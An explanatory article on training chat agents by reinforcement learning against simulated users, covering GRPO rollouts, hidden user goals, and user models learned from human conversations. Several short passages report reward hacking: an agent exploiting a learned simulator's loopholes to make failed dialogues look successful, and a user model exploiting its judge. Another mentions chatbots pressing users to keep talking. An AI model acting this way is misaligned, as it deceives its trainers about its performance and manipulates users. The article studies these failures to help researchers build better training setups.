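# Training AI Agents in Multi-Turn Dialogue with Simulated Users

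## Why agents are trained on simulated users

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. Repeatedly sampling from those probabilities produces sentences. A chat assistant is a language model trained further to answer people, and developers can do some of that training in conversation. The assistant in training, called the agent, exchanges messages with a second program, called a user simulator, which plays the user. A score for how the conversation went determines how the agent's internal settings change.

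### Policies, rewards and advantages

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with scores rather than examples. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) describes dialogue in these terms. At each step the agent observes a state, which for a chat assistant is the conversation so far. It takes an action (a reply), receives a reward (a number), and observes a new state once the user has answered. The agent's rule for choosing a reply in each state is its policy. For a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible replies, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The reward depends on the agent's job. In Gao and colleagues' scheme, a booking system is rewarded for finishing the task in few turns, while a social chatbot is rewarded for keeping the user talking.

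Suppose a user writes, "Help me write a letter to my landlord," without mentioning a hidden goal, which is to get a deposit back. The training program generates four complete conversations, called rollouts, from this opening. In two of them, the agent asks what the letter is about before drafting, and an LLM judge (another language model, used for scoring) gives each conversation 8 out of 10. In the other two, the agent guesses that something needs repairing, writes the wrong letter, and scores 4. Each rollout's advantage is its score minus a baseline, here the average score of 6. The update makes the agent's replies in the two better conversations more probable and those in the other two less probable.

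Comparing rollouts of the same task in this way is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) recounts. For rollout *i* in a group of *G*, with rewards *r*, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The standard deviation of 8, 8, 4 and 4 is 2, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, takes its baseline from a separate network that predicts rewards. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) points out that GRPO saves both computation and engineering work by omitting this network. However, if all four conversations had scored 8, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the group. The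 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a variant that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which would give +2 and −2 here. This removes a bias towards tasks on which nearly every attempt gets the same score.

### What single replies leave out

Developers can do all of this without a simulated user. They can take a recorded conversation, cut it off just before one of the assistant's replies, have the agent write that reply, and score it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes this as single-turn training. It is cheap to run and the user's messages are real, but nobody answers what the agent wrote. In the landlord example, developers would score the agent's question on its own, and the agent would never write the better letter that the question leads to. *Quantifying the Utility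 of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) gives clarifying questions as its example of an action whose benefit comes only in later turns.

An agent trained on conversations recorded with another model also practises continuing that model's conversations, whereas in use it has to continue its own. In WildChat, the large collection of real conversations that Suh and colleagues worked with, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the assistant's side. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) calls this problem covariate shift, meaning that the inputs the agent sees in training follow a different distribution from those it sees in use.

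Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give the example of a mathematics tutor, trained only on expert-written records, that makes a small logical error in its first turn. A real student would object or get confused, and the conversation would then no longer resemble those records. The tutor has had no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, so it may well add new ones. Harmless habits build up in the same way. The agent in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* often began its replies with "Okay", and once it had to continue its own conversations, the habit appeared in the history of every later turn.

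Single-turn training is still a strong method. Suh and colleagues trained a single-turn agent with the same judges, scoring rubric and algorithm they used for simulated conversations, then tested the agents on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. The single-turn agent beat the untrained agent in 67.9% of comparisons. It also beat every agent trained with a prompted simulator, and was about even (49.3%) with the agent whose simulator had learned from human messages. WildBench somewhat favors single-turn training because it tests the same task, a single reply to a recorded history, and gives no credit for a well-timed question. Even so, training on real histories seems to help considerably, and a simulator probably has to be fairly realistic before the extra turns make up for losing them.

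### Why not practise on people

Live users would supply both real messages and real consequences, but training requires too many conversations. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) judges it impractical to learn from scratch with real users for this reason. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds the cold-start problem. An agent with a poor initial policy rarely succeeds, so it has few successes to learn from, and the people talking to it lose patience and leave.

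Suh and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of what it would cost to use people instead of simulated users. One of the 16 training runs their project needed took about 300 steps of 320 conversations each, or 96,000 conversations, and finished in about three days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The people in their later user study earned the equivalent of $15 an hour and took a median of 78 seconds to write a message. At that pace, writing five user messages for each of the 96,000 conversations would take about 10,400 hours and cost $156,000 in pay, not counting the time spent reading replies.

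Researchers also have to protect people from an agent that has not finished training. For a study with 283 participants, Suh and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board, ran every reply through a moderation filter before displaying it, and put a report button on each one, which nobody used. But those were finished agents doing ordinary writing tasks, whereas an agent still in reinforcement learning routinely tries unusual replies.

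### From rules to language models

Simulated users are much older than chat assistants. Kwan and colleagues credit Levin and colleagues, in 1997, with first treating a dialogue system's choice of what to say next as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement-learning problem. Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert developed the idea in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), where they argued that designing a dialogue system is an optimisation problem and that algorithms can find the best strategy from data. According to Li and colleagues, the user model in this early work based the probability of each user action only on the system's last action. Because it had no goal and no memory of earlier turns, a simulated traveller could ask for a flight to Boston and confirm one to Denver two turns later.

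A dialogue system needs recorded conversations to train on, but there are none to record until a system works. Recorded collections typically held about a thousand dialogues, when training needed about ten thousand. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) addressed this shortage with an agenda-based simulator that used hand-written rules.

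The simulator begins each dialogue with a random goal, which consists of constraints and requests. In the worked example, the constraints are a bar, in the centre, that serves beer, and the requests are for its name, address and phone number. The program turns each item into a pending user intention and stacks these up, with "goodbye" at the bottom. On each turn, the simulated user expresses one or more intentions taken from the top. It opens by asking for a nice bar serving beer. The system offers a wine bar and asks about the price range, which adds two intentions to the stack, an answer to the price question ("cheap") and, above it, a correction about the beer. The user therefore makes the correction first and gives the answer on the next turn. When the system finally names Murphy's on Main Square, the simulator removes the requests for name and address, leaving the phone number and the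 goodbye. The number of intentions taken per turn is random and usually small, with probabilities set by the designers.

Schatzmann and colleagues trained a tourist-information system on 60,000 of these dialogues, starting from a random policy. The system earned 20 points for success and lost 1 for every turn, and its performance levelled off at about 14 points after roughly 25,000 dialogues. They then tested it with 40 people. It recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 spoken dialogues (90.6%), even though the speech recogniser's word error rate was close to 30%. This was an early success for simulated training. However, the test included no rival policy and every task had a solution, so it gives little evidence of how much a better simulator might have improved the system. A follow-up, *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, fitted the hand-set probabilities to real dialogues.

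Li and colleagues later built an agenda-based simulator for booking cinema tickets, with user goals drawn from 280 labelled dialogues and a neural network to phrase some of the messages. They considered rules a safe way to train an agent, but laborious because every new domain needs its own set. They were warier of simulators learned from data, since an agent could exploit the model's errors and loopholes to make failed dialogues look successful.

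Large language models removed most of the labour of building simulated users. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* that one pretrained model can now simulate users across many tasks, using instructions instead of task-specific data. Suh and colleagues call the prompted simulator, an ordinary assistant model instructed to play a user, the most common approach. They prompt the model with a goal and instructions to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes, and send a stop signal once it is satisfied or the agent can help no further. A prompted simulator needs no human data, but its messages tend to be more cooperative and better organised than people's.

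The third option is a user model, a language model fine-tuned on the human side of recorded conversations. It applies the same idea as Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert's probabilities on a much larger scale. Its weakness is that it depends on recordings, which become outdated. Suh and colleagues trained their main user model on WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and people may well write differently to assistants in 2026.

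As of 2026, simulated users are used for much more than training. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions their use in evaluating personalised systems and in social science research. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups user simulators with programs that predict how a web page or a terminal will respond to an action, and finds that researchers use the whole group to generate training data, train agents interactively and test them. Among the papers on training, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) covers agents that operate software tools for users who leave out information, and *MIMESIS* (2026) first trains a user model on human conversations, then freezes it and trains an agent against it.

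### The simulator determines what the agent practises

Suh and colleagues describe the user as the environment's transition function because the user determines the next state, given the conversation so far and the agent's latest reply. The rules do this in a game such as chess. When a program plays the user, it determines which conversations take place, and the agent can learn only from those. If the simulated user answers every clarifying question patiently and in full, the agent learns that asking has almost no downside, although some real people would reply "just guess". Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes a badly flawed edit to a document. A person would send it back, but a compliant simulator may accept it with a compliment, which gives the agent no reason to do better.

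The effect appears even before the agent is trained. Suh and colleagues ran the same untrained agent with different simulators and had the same judges score the conversations. The agent averaged 68.5 out of 100 with a prompted simulator and 60.9 with a user model trained on human messages.

Training makes this harder to control because the agent's replies keep changing, which changes the rest of the conversation. Suh and colleagues list keeping the simulator realistic as the policy changes among the method's open problems. By the end of a run, a user model that learned how people answered GPT-3.5 in 2023 must respond to an agent that writes quite differently.

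## How the two models take turns

To produce each simulated conversation, a program draws a task, gives the task's goal to the simulator, and calls the agent and the simulator alternately until the simulator sends an end signal or the conversation reaches a turn limit. Each model receives only the text that the program passes to it, so the people who write the program decide what each model can find out.

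### One rollout, step by step

In the notation of *MIMESIS*, $H_t$ is the conversation up to and including the user's latest message $x_t$, $y_t$ is the agent's reply, and $x_{t+1}$ is the user's next turn. With $z$ for the hidden goal, as in Suh and colleagues, one exchange is

$$y_t \sim \pi(H_t), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim u(z, H_t, y_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $u$ is the simulator, and $\sim$ means "sampled from". The program adds both messages to the history, so that $H_{t+1} = (H_t, y_t, x_{t+1})$, and repeats. The goal $z$ appears only on the simulator's side. In pseudocode:

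```
goal, opening = draw_task()
history = [opening]
for t in 1 to max_turns:
    reply = agent(history)
    add reply to history
    if t == max_turns: stop
    message = simulator(goal, history)
    if message == END: stop
    add message to history
score = judge(goal, history)
```

For GRPO, the program runs this loop several times with the same goal. Suh and colleagues used 64 tasks per training step and ran five rollouts of each. In one version, they gave the simulated user a random personality, such as impatient or careless with spelling, and kept it the same across all five rollouts of a task. Otherwise, a rollout with an easygoing user would have scored well regardless of the agent's replies.

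The goals can come from recorded conversations. Suh and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-32B, read each complete WildChat conversation and summarise what the user was trying to achieve. Because the summary covers the whole conversation, a simulated user may begin with an aim that the real person only arrived at halfway through. For customer-service agents, designers usually write the goal themselves, together with a database that the agent can search and change. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the agent in *MUA-RL* on 165 such tasks (115 for a shop and 50 for an airline), with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the user.

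### Booking a train

Suppose the hidden goal $z$ is a ticket from York to London on 20 March, arriving before noon. The simulator opens with $x_1$, a request for a ticket from York to London that leaves out the date. The agent's reply, $y_1$, asks which day the user is travelling and whether they have to arrive by a particular time. In $x_2$ the simulator answers that it is 20 March, before noon. The agent searches the timetable, books the 8:02, and confirms the booking in $y_2$. That makes four turns, after which the simulator sends its end signal. The models receive the following:

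| Model called | Context it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | $z$ | $x_1$, the request without a date |
| Agent | $x_1$ | $y_1$, the question about day and time |
| Simulator | $z, x_1, y_1$ | $x_2$, the date and the deadline |
| Agent | $x_1, y_1, x_2$ | a timetable search |
| Agent | $x_1, y_1, x_2$, the search and its results | a booking |
| Agent | all of the above, the booking and its result | $y_2$, the confirmation |
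| Simulator | $z, x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ | the end signal |
| Judge | $z, x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ | a score |

The agent learns the date only because it asked. The judge needs $z$ to catch mistakes that the conversation doesn't reveal. If the agent had booked a seat for tomorrow without asking, and the simulator had let this pass, the conversation would look like quick and polite service. Only a judge that had the goal could tell that the ticket was for the wrong day. Suh and colleagues gave their judges the goal so that they could score the agent on what the user wanted. Tasks with a database often don't need a judge. Zhao, Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not.

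### Keeping the goal from the agent

If $z$ were in the agent's context, the agent could book the right train in its first reply. Every rollout would probably get the same high score, which would give GRPO no training signal. If the scores did differ, the agent might learn that asking questions wastes turns. An agent trained this way would guess a real customer's travel date, because that date would not be in its context at the start.

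The simulator can also leak the goal by stating all of it in the opening message. To prevent this, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, instructed their simulator to send one short message at a time and reveal only what the current step needs. Their simulator also writes private notes before each message, including a list of the facts it has not yet revealed. The program has to remove these notes, since the agent could otherwise read the missing details from the list. The simulator in *MIMESIS* likewise writes a private thought, and the agent receives only the message that follows.

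*Snippet-based Conversational Recommender System* (2024) covers systems that recommend products in conversation, where the simulated user has a particular item in mind. It warns that a language model told not to disclose the answer may still disclose it, and recommends keeping the answer out of the model's context. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a related leak, in which the simulated messages repeat items from the user's history word for word.

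This advice is only partly practical for the train traveller. The simulator needs the date to answer the question, but it doesn't need the number of the correct train. Suh and colleagues adapted a simulator prompt that has a field for either the user's full request or a reference answer, and an instruction not to copy it. They put only a summary of the goal in that field, which seems safer.

A simulator can cause the opposite problem by making up facts. If the agent asks for a booking number that is not in the goal, a language model may well invent one, and the agent will then search for a booking that does not exist. The simulator in Zhao, Wen and colleagues has to reply that it does not have the number. *ToolTurns* (2026) is a benchmark in which the simulator holds back details such as dates and locations until the agent asks. Its slightly looser rule lets the simulated user introduce new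 preferences, but forbids it from attributing names, numbers or dates to the agent unless they appeared in the dialogue.

### Where the conversation starts

The opening message can be generated, as in the train example, or taken from a real person. Suh and colleagues tried both with the same prompted simulator. The untrained agent's average score fell from 68.5 with generated openings to 63.3 with real ones. That drop is about two-thirds of the difference between 68.5 and the agent's 60.9 with the user model, whose conversations also began with real messages. Training with real openings also produced a somewhat better agent, which beat the one trained on generated openings in 55.2% of comparisons on WildBench. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also combines a generated description of the goal with a real first message.

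Developers can go further and start from a conversation prefix, meaning the first several turns of a recorded conversation. Suh and colleagues propose branching off at any turn of a real conversation and simulating only a few turns from there, which gives the simulator's errors fewer turns to build up. But an agent that gets only one or two further turns may never learn the value of a question whose benefit comes later. The agent also has to continue from replies that a different assistant wrote.

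*Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2023) used prefixes to test GPT-3. The model played both sides of three planning tasks, starting from the first 50% or 75% of a dialogue between two people. In a task about planning a day out, longer prefixes led to better plans. In a task about assigning reviewers to papers, GPT-3 failed with any prefix, because it could not work out the best assignment even after the people had exchanged the relevant information. GPT-3 is now a very old model, but the general problem remains that a good prefix can complete much of the task for the agent, or leave it with the one step it cannot do.

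### When the conversation stops

Suh and colleagues stopped every conversation after five exchanges, which was enough to cover 91% of those in WildChat. Zhao, Wang and colleagues allowed up to 30 interaction turns because their agents had to look things up and make changes as well as talk. A limit keeps the amount of computation under control, but it also affects what the agent learns. With five exchanges, each question uses up a fifth of the conversation, and an agent that asks five questions never delivers anything. Lin and colleagues discourage long conversations more directly by including a penalty for every message in the objective, which the agent has to weigh against the quality of the final decision.

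Most simulators can end the conversation before the limit. The prompted simulator in Suh and colleagues uses the same end signal for satisfaction and for giving up, so the program cannot treat an early ending as a success, and the judge has to determine from the conversation which happened. Lin and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by ending a dialogue only when the user formally accepts a proposal. In *ToolTurns*, the simulator makes a follow-up request after the agent declares that it has finished, so an agent that stops too early has to deal with the consequences in the next part of the dialogue.

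Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, built a user model for which leaving is the central decision. They trained it on conversations between players and characters in an online game. Each of its messages begins with a marker for either continuing or terminating, and the probability $P$ that it gives to terminating determines the agent's reward for that turn:

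$$p = \min(2\alpha P,\ 1), \qquad r = 1 - p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the user leaves once $P$ reaches 0.5. If $P$ is 0.3, then $p$ is 0.6 and the agent receives 0.4. The researchers raise $\alpha$ during training but keep the user model frozen, so the agent has to become more interesting to keep the same user. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the agent receives only 0.1 for the same reply, and at about 1.67 the user leaves.

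This reward makes sense for a game character, whose job is to hold the player's attention. It would be a poor one for a booking agent, because a satisfied traveller should leave quickly. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that even a social chatbot can prolong a conversation by asking repetitive questions or pressing the user to stay.

### Randomness and repetition

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At 0 the model always takes the most probable next piece of text, while at 1 it samples from its learned probabilities unchanged. Suh and colleagues used 1.0 for the agent, 0.7 for the simulator and 0 for the judges. The agent's replies need to vary because GRPO would have nothing to compare if all five were identical. Variety in the simulator exposes the agent to more kinds of user, but it also means that two identical replies can get different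 scores because the simulated user reacted differently.

User models also tend to send the same message twice. When this happened, Suh and colleagues discarded the message and sampled another, raising the temperature by 0.05 on each attempt up to a maximum of 1.0. This is sensible when the model is stuck, but people repeat themselves too. In the human tests by Lin and colleagues, participants kept telling GPT-3 things like "I cannot make any flights on Friday" because it kept ignoring them. A filter that removed every repetition would also remove one of the clearest signs that the agent has ignored what the user said.

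### Tool calls between user turns

In the train example, the agent acted twice, with a search and a booking, before it spoke to the user again. Zhao, Wen and colleagues call everything the agent does between two user messages a user-to-user segment. Their 8-billion-parameter agent averaged about nine segments per conversation, and 43% of the segments contained more than one separate stretch of agent output. The agent's history includes the tool calls and their results, but the simulator's history leaves them out because a customer on the phone cannot see the company's database.

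The program also swaps the role labels before calling the simulator. Chat models learn to write the assistant's side of a conversation, so the program labels the simulator's earlier messages as the assistant's and the agent's as the user's.

Zhao, Wen and colleagues had their simulator label what it was doing in each message. Across 154,219 segments in one training run, it supplied a requested fact in 36% and agreed with the agent's proposal in 32%. It was vague in 12% and objected to a proposal in under 3%. Between the first and last thirds of training, agreement rose from 26% to 37% and vagueness fell by half. The simulator was frozen, so this change came from the agent, which had presumably become better at asking for information and making acceptable proposals. However, the simulator assigned the labels itself, and its instructions described vagueness as rare, so these percentages don't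 measure how often real customers object.

Conversations that involve tools can also end after too many failed actions, as in some telephone-support tasks where only the user can change the phone's settings. In one test, an agent guided the user through all four necessary changes, but then tried to run the final speed test itself instead of asking the user to do it. This was the fifth rejected action, so the test program ended the conversation before the result could be checked.

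### Sparrow's self-play

DeepMind used a different loop for Sparrow, a chatbot that answered questions with evidence from Google Search. The same model wrote the user's messages, the agent's replies and the search queries, with a different prompt for each role. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained Sparrow to give replies that people preferred and to follow 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice.

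Each of Sparrow's training episodes consisted of a single statement. The program drew an unfinished dialogue from a buffer, had Sparrow write the next statement in the appropriate role, and scored that statement. If the statement was valid and scored above a minimum, the program put the extended dialogue back in the buffer so that it could be continued in a later episode. Conversations could grow this way up to 12 statements. The starting points included questions from a public dataset, human conversations cut off at random places, and hostile questions written by another language model.

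Self-play therefore gave Sparrow practice at continuing its own conversations, which single-turn training on recorded dialogues does not. But Sparrow was rewarded for each statement immediately, and later turns could not change that reward. The reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, gave a clarifying question the same score whether or not it led to a better answer.

Sparrow's user also differed from the traveller with a date in mind because it had no separate goal for the agent to discover. Its context held a role prompt and the dialogue so far. Training changed the user's side as well as the agent's because the same preference model scored both, but only the agent's statements had to follow the rules. The preference model was trained on the choices of raters who picked the best of several possible user messages. Raters may prefer questions that are clearer and more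 polite than the ones people really type.

The finished system broke the rules in 8% of conversations in which people tried to make it do so, and raters preferred its answers to those of the prompted model it started from. It is hard to say how much of this came from self-play, because the comparisons Glaese and colleagues describe measure the effects of the rule scores and the hostile questions, both of which reduced violations.

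## How a user model is learned from human conversations

Sparrow used the same model for the user and the assistant, and most prompted simulators are assistant models too. Developers train these models to give complete, well-organised and unambiguous answers. People writing to an assistant, by contrast, leave out details, type as little as possible and explain themselves later, if at all. A prompt telling the model to act like a user has to override much of its training, and often fails to.

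*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) showed this with two tests. In the first, a simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompted to play the user, answered its own question in about 61% of 2,000 conversations. In the second, the assistant can't answer the user's question and offers help with something else. GPT-4o dropped its original question 29% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and weaker assistant, did better on both tests. These models date from 2024, but *MIMESIS* reports that prompted models from 2026 still make customer-service tasks easier than real users do.

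### Predicting the user's side

The basic remedy is to train a model on the other half of the conversation. Assistant training often takes recorded conversations and adjusts the model to make the assistant's replies more probable. Role-swapped fine-tuning uses the same kind of recording but makes the user's messages more probable. For a conversation with $n$ user messages, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

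$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n+1} \sum_{k} \log u_\phi\left(x_{t,k} \mid z, H_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, x_{t,<k}\right)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the user model's parameters, and $x_{t,k}$ is the $k$-th token, or piece of text, in the user's message $x_t$. The model predicts each token from the goal $z$, the conversation up to the assistant's last reply, and the tokens already in the message. It predicts the opening message from the goal alone. The last turn, $x_{n+1}$, is an end marker that researchers have to add because people usually leave without saying goodbye.

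In a training example from Suh and colleagues, the user's goal is to turn a website into a PDF. The user asks for this, and the assistant lists some steps. The user then asks whether the assistant can do it, the assistant explains that it can't, and the user leaves. The loss covers only the user's two messages and the end marker. The assistant's replies stay in the context so that the user model can react to them.

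Suppose a user's message has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. The loss is $-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.25$, or about 2.08. Researchers usually report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Here it is about 2.8, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time.

### The WildChat recipe

Suh and colleagues started with 837,989 conversations from a version of WildChat that excludes toxic ones. Removing duplicates and non-English conversations left 474,405. They then dropped any conversation whose first message contained a seven-word sequence found more than 100 times in the collection, since people had mostly copied these sequences from stock prompts. This removed more than a third of the remaining conversations.

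Qwen3-32B wrote a goal for each of the remaining 301,396 conversations. The researchers used 268,636 of them for training and the rest for validation and testing. They used scrambled IP addresses to identify each person's conversations and put them all in the same set. Otherwise the user model could have done well on the test by recognising the habits of someone it had trained on.

Training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters, took two passes through the data and 120 GPU-hours. Its perplexity on the validation conversations fell from 7.43 to 4.22, which means the typical probability it gave to each token of a real user's message rose from about 13% to 24%. Larger models did better, with a perplexity of 4.85 at 7 billion parameters and 4.01 at 32 billion. The best version often came early in the second pass, so more passes would probably not have helped.

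Suh and colleagues report that perplexity on human messages is normally 20 or more, but theirs was low even before training because the goal revealed what the messages would be about. The goal therefore has to be vague enough that the model must still work out what to say. Naous and colleagues found that a user model simply repeats a goal that includes every detail, while without a goal developers can't direct the conversation to a particular task, so they used a short summary without specifics.

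Perplexity is also a fairly easy test. The model always continues a real conversation, so perplexity doesn't measure the errors that build up over a rollout.

### How realistic an imitator is

UserLM, from Naous and colleagues, was the model for this recipe. They trained it on 343,951 WildChat conversations, starting from a base version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, meaning one that had not yet learned to be an assistant. Starting from the assistant version gave worse results, presumably because the model first had to unlearn its habits. They compared UserLM with GPT-4o and, where possible, with real users from PRISM, a separate collection of conversations:

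| Measure | GPT-4o, prompted | UserLM | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Word overlap with the stated goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Detector's confidence that a human wrote the message | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Leaves when the real user left (F1 score) | 1.4 | 63.5 | n/a |
| Stays in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | n/a |
| Keeps to its own question | 71.0% | 94.7% | n/a |

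The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both ending a conversation too early and continuing it too long. GPT-4o almost never ended one. UserLM was trained on many examples of users doing so. Its 343,951 conversations produced 1,047,930 training examples, including one per conversation in which the user leaves, so the end marker was the target in about a third of them.

These improvements are large and hard to attribute to prompting, since Naous and colleagues had already chosen the best of several prompts for GPT-4o. But most of the measures concern style and whether the model stays in the user's role. Messages can have varied vocabulary and pass a detector without being what a person would have said at that point.

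The researchers also had GPT-4o act as the assistant in 65 mathematics and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. UserLM conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added its own requirements, such as a particular name for a function. The researchers interpret the lower score as a more realistic estimate of the assistant's performance, and it may be, since real users also omit information and add requirements. But the experiment had no real users, so it can't show how much of the drop came from realistic difficulty and how much from a small model losing track of its task.

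### Matching the user's state

The loss treats the recorded message as the only right answer. Someone who wrote "not a good start" could just as easily have written "bad idea", but the loss does not reward a model that predicts "bad idea" for matching the person's opinion. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models trained by imitation therefore learn a person's emojis and tone before they learn what the person thinks. In its tests, these models often sounded like the real user while taking the opposite position.

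They propose comparing the states that two messages express. If $M(x)$ is the set of states in the real message, such as sympathy for wildfire victims or disagreement with a policy, the aim is a generated message $\hat{x}$ that minimises

$$\sum_{j} \left| \mathbb{1}[s_j \in M(\hat{x})] - \mathbb{1}[s_j \in M(x)] \right|$$

Each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the message expresses state $s_j$ and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum counts states that are missing and states that shouldn't be there. A single score for the whole message is a poor training signal. If the real user was sympathetic, opposed to the policy and sarcastic, three messages that each match a different one of these states may receive the same reward, which doesn't indicate which part of each message to keep.

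HumanLM therefore trains the model on each type of state separately. Each batch covers one of six dimensions (belief, goal, emotion, value, stance or communication style), and the model describes the user's state on that dimension. An LLM judge compares several descriptions with the real message and scores them from 0 to 1, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. HumanLM also trains the model to write whole messages, with a reasoning step in which it can draw on these states.

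The data consisted of 216,000 responses from 26,000 people, including news comments, book reviews, emails and WildChat conversations. HumanLM's average score for matching the real response was 16.3% higher than the best alternative's, but still only 13.2 out of 100. For conversations with assistants, the improvement was just 4.3%, from 5.83 to 6.08. One likely reason is that WildChat doesn't identify its users precisely enough to build profiles, which HumanLM had for every other kind of data. In a study with 111 people, participants wrote a response to a Reddit post and then compared it with three simulated ones. They rated HumanLM's as the most similar to their own 41.4% of the time, against 30.6% for the untrained model. This is decent evidence that the method captures opinions, but weak evidence of how well it simulates the third or fourth message in a conversation with an agent.

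### Passing for the real user

Turing-RL drops the requirement to match a particular message. Wang and colleagues show a judge the person's earlier messages, the current conversation and two possible next messages, one real and one generated. The judge gives a score $s$ from 1 (the real message is clearly the human one) to 7 (the generated message is), and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

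A score of 4, meaning that the judge can't tell, earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. The researchers added this cap because in early experiments the model learned to look more human to the judge than the humans did, which suggested that it was exploiting the judge.

Turing-RL trains an 8-billion-parameter model on PRISM conversations and, separately, on Reddit threads, first by imitation and then by GRPO with the Turing reward. For comparison, a second model started from the same point but trained with a reward for similarity to the real message, adapted from HumanLM. Participants then saw pairs of messages and guessed which one the real user had written. For PRISM, they picked the Turing-RL message 57% of the time, the similarity-trained model's 50% and the imitator's 49%. For Reddit, they picked the Turing-RL and similarity-trained models' messages about 50% of the time each,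 and the imitator's 41%. An LLM judge that neither model had trained with rated the Turing-RL and similarity-trained models about equal at matching what users had said.

Surprisingly, people chose the generated message over the real one more than half the time. Real messages can look strange out of context. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the real user changes the subject, while every model's message stays on the topic of the previous reply. A reward for seeming human may favour typical messages over the odd ones people also send, and an agent needs practice with both. People in the test also judge only one message at a time, so a simulator could pass at every turn and still be far too patient over a whole conversation.

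Wang and colleagues acknowledge a different risk, that a model trained to pass for a specific person is well suited to impersonating that person.

### Adding the user's private reactions

A user who finds an answer useless may simply rephrase the question, so the complaint never appears in the record. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* deals with this by having the user model write a private evaluation, $e$, before each message:

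$$u_\phi(e_{t+1}, x_{t+1} \mid z, H_t, y_t) = u_\phi(e_{t+1} \mid z, H_t, y_t)\; u_\phi(x_{t+1} \mid e_{t+1}, z, H_t, y_t)$$

The evaluation contains a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant followed the instruction, whether the user will criticise or praise the assistant, and a few words of feedback. The training loss is the same kind as before but covers the evaluation as well as the message. The ratings can also serve as the agent's reward.

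WildChat contains no such evaluations, so Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro generated 238,636 of them from the transcripts. They are guesses, and some sound like an observer's description rather than the user's own thoughts. For instance, one thought in the paper's example begins "The user is reporting a JSON parsing error".

Even so, the evaluations made the simulated messages more realistic in most comparisons. The realism score compares statistics such as vocabulary and sentence structure with those of real messages, and 1 is a perfect match. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 with evaluations, 0.77 with plain imitation and 0.51 with prompting. Plain imitation did slightly better with 27 billion parameters (0.86 against 0.85), and at every size it was better at criticising the assistant when real users had. Models that wrote evaluations criticised too rarely, which is a serious fault in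 a simulator meant to tell an agent when it has failed.

A test on 909 conversations rated by people is more encouraging. The 12-billion-parameter model's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.40, compared with 0.30 for the prompted model of the same size. The advantage shrank to 0.04 at 27 billion parameters. Gemini's guesses evidently contain some information about satisfaction, though a correlation of 0.40 leaves most of the variation in the human ratings unexplained.

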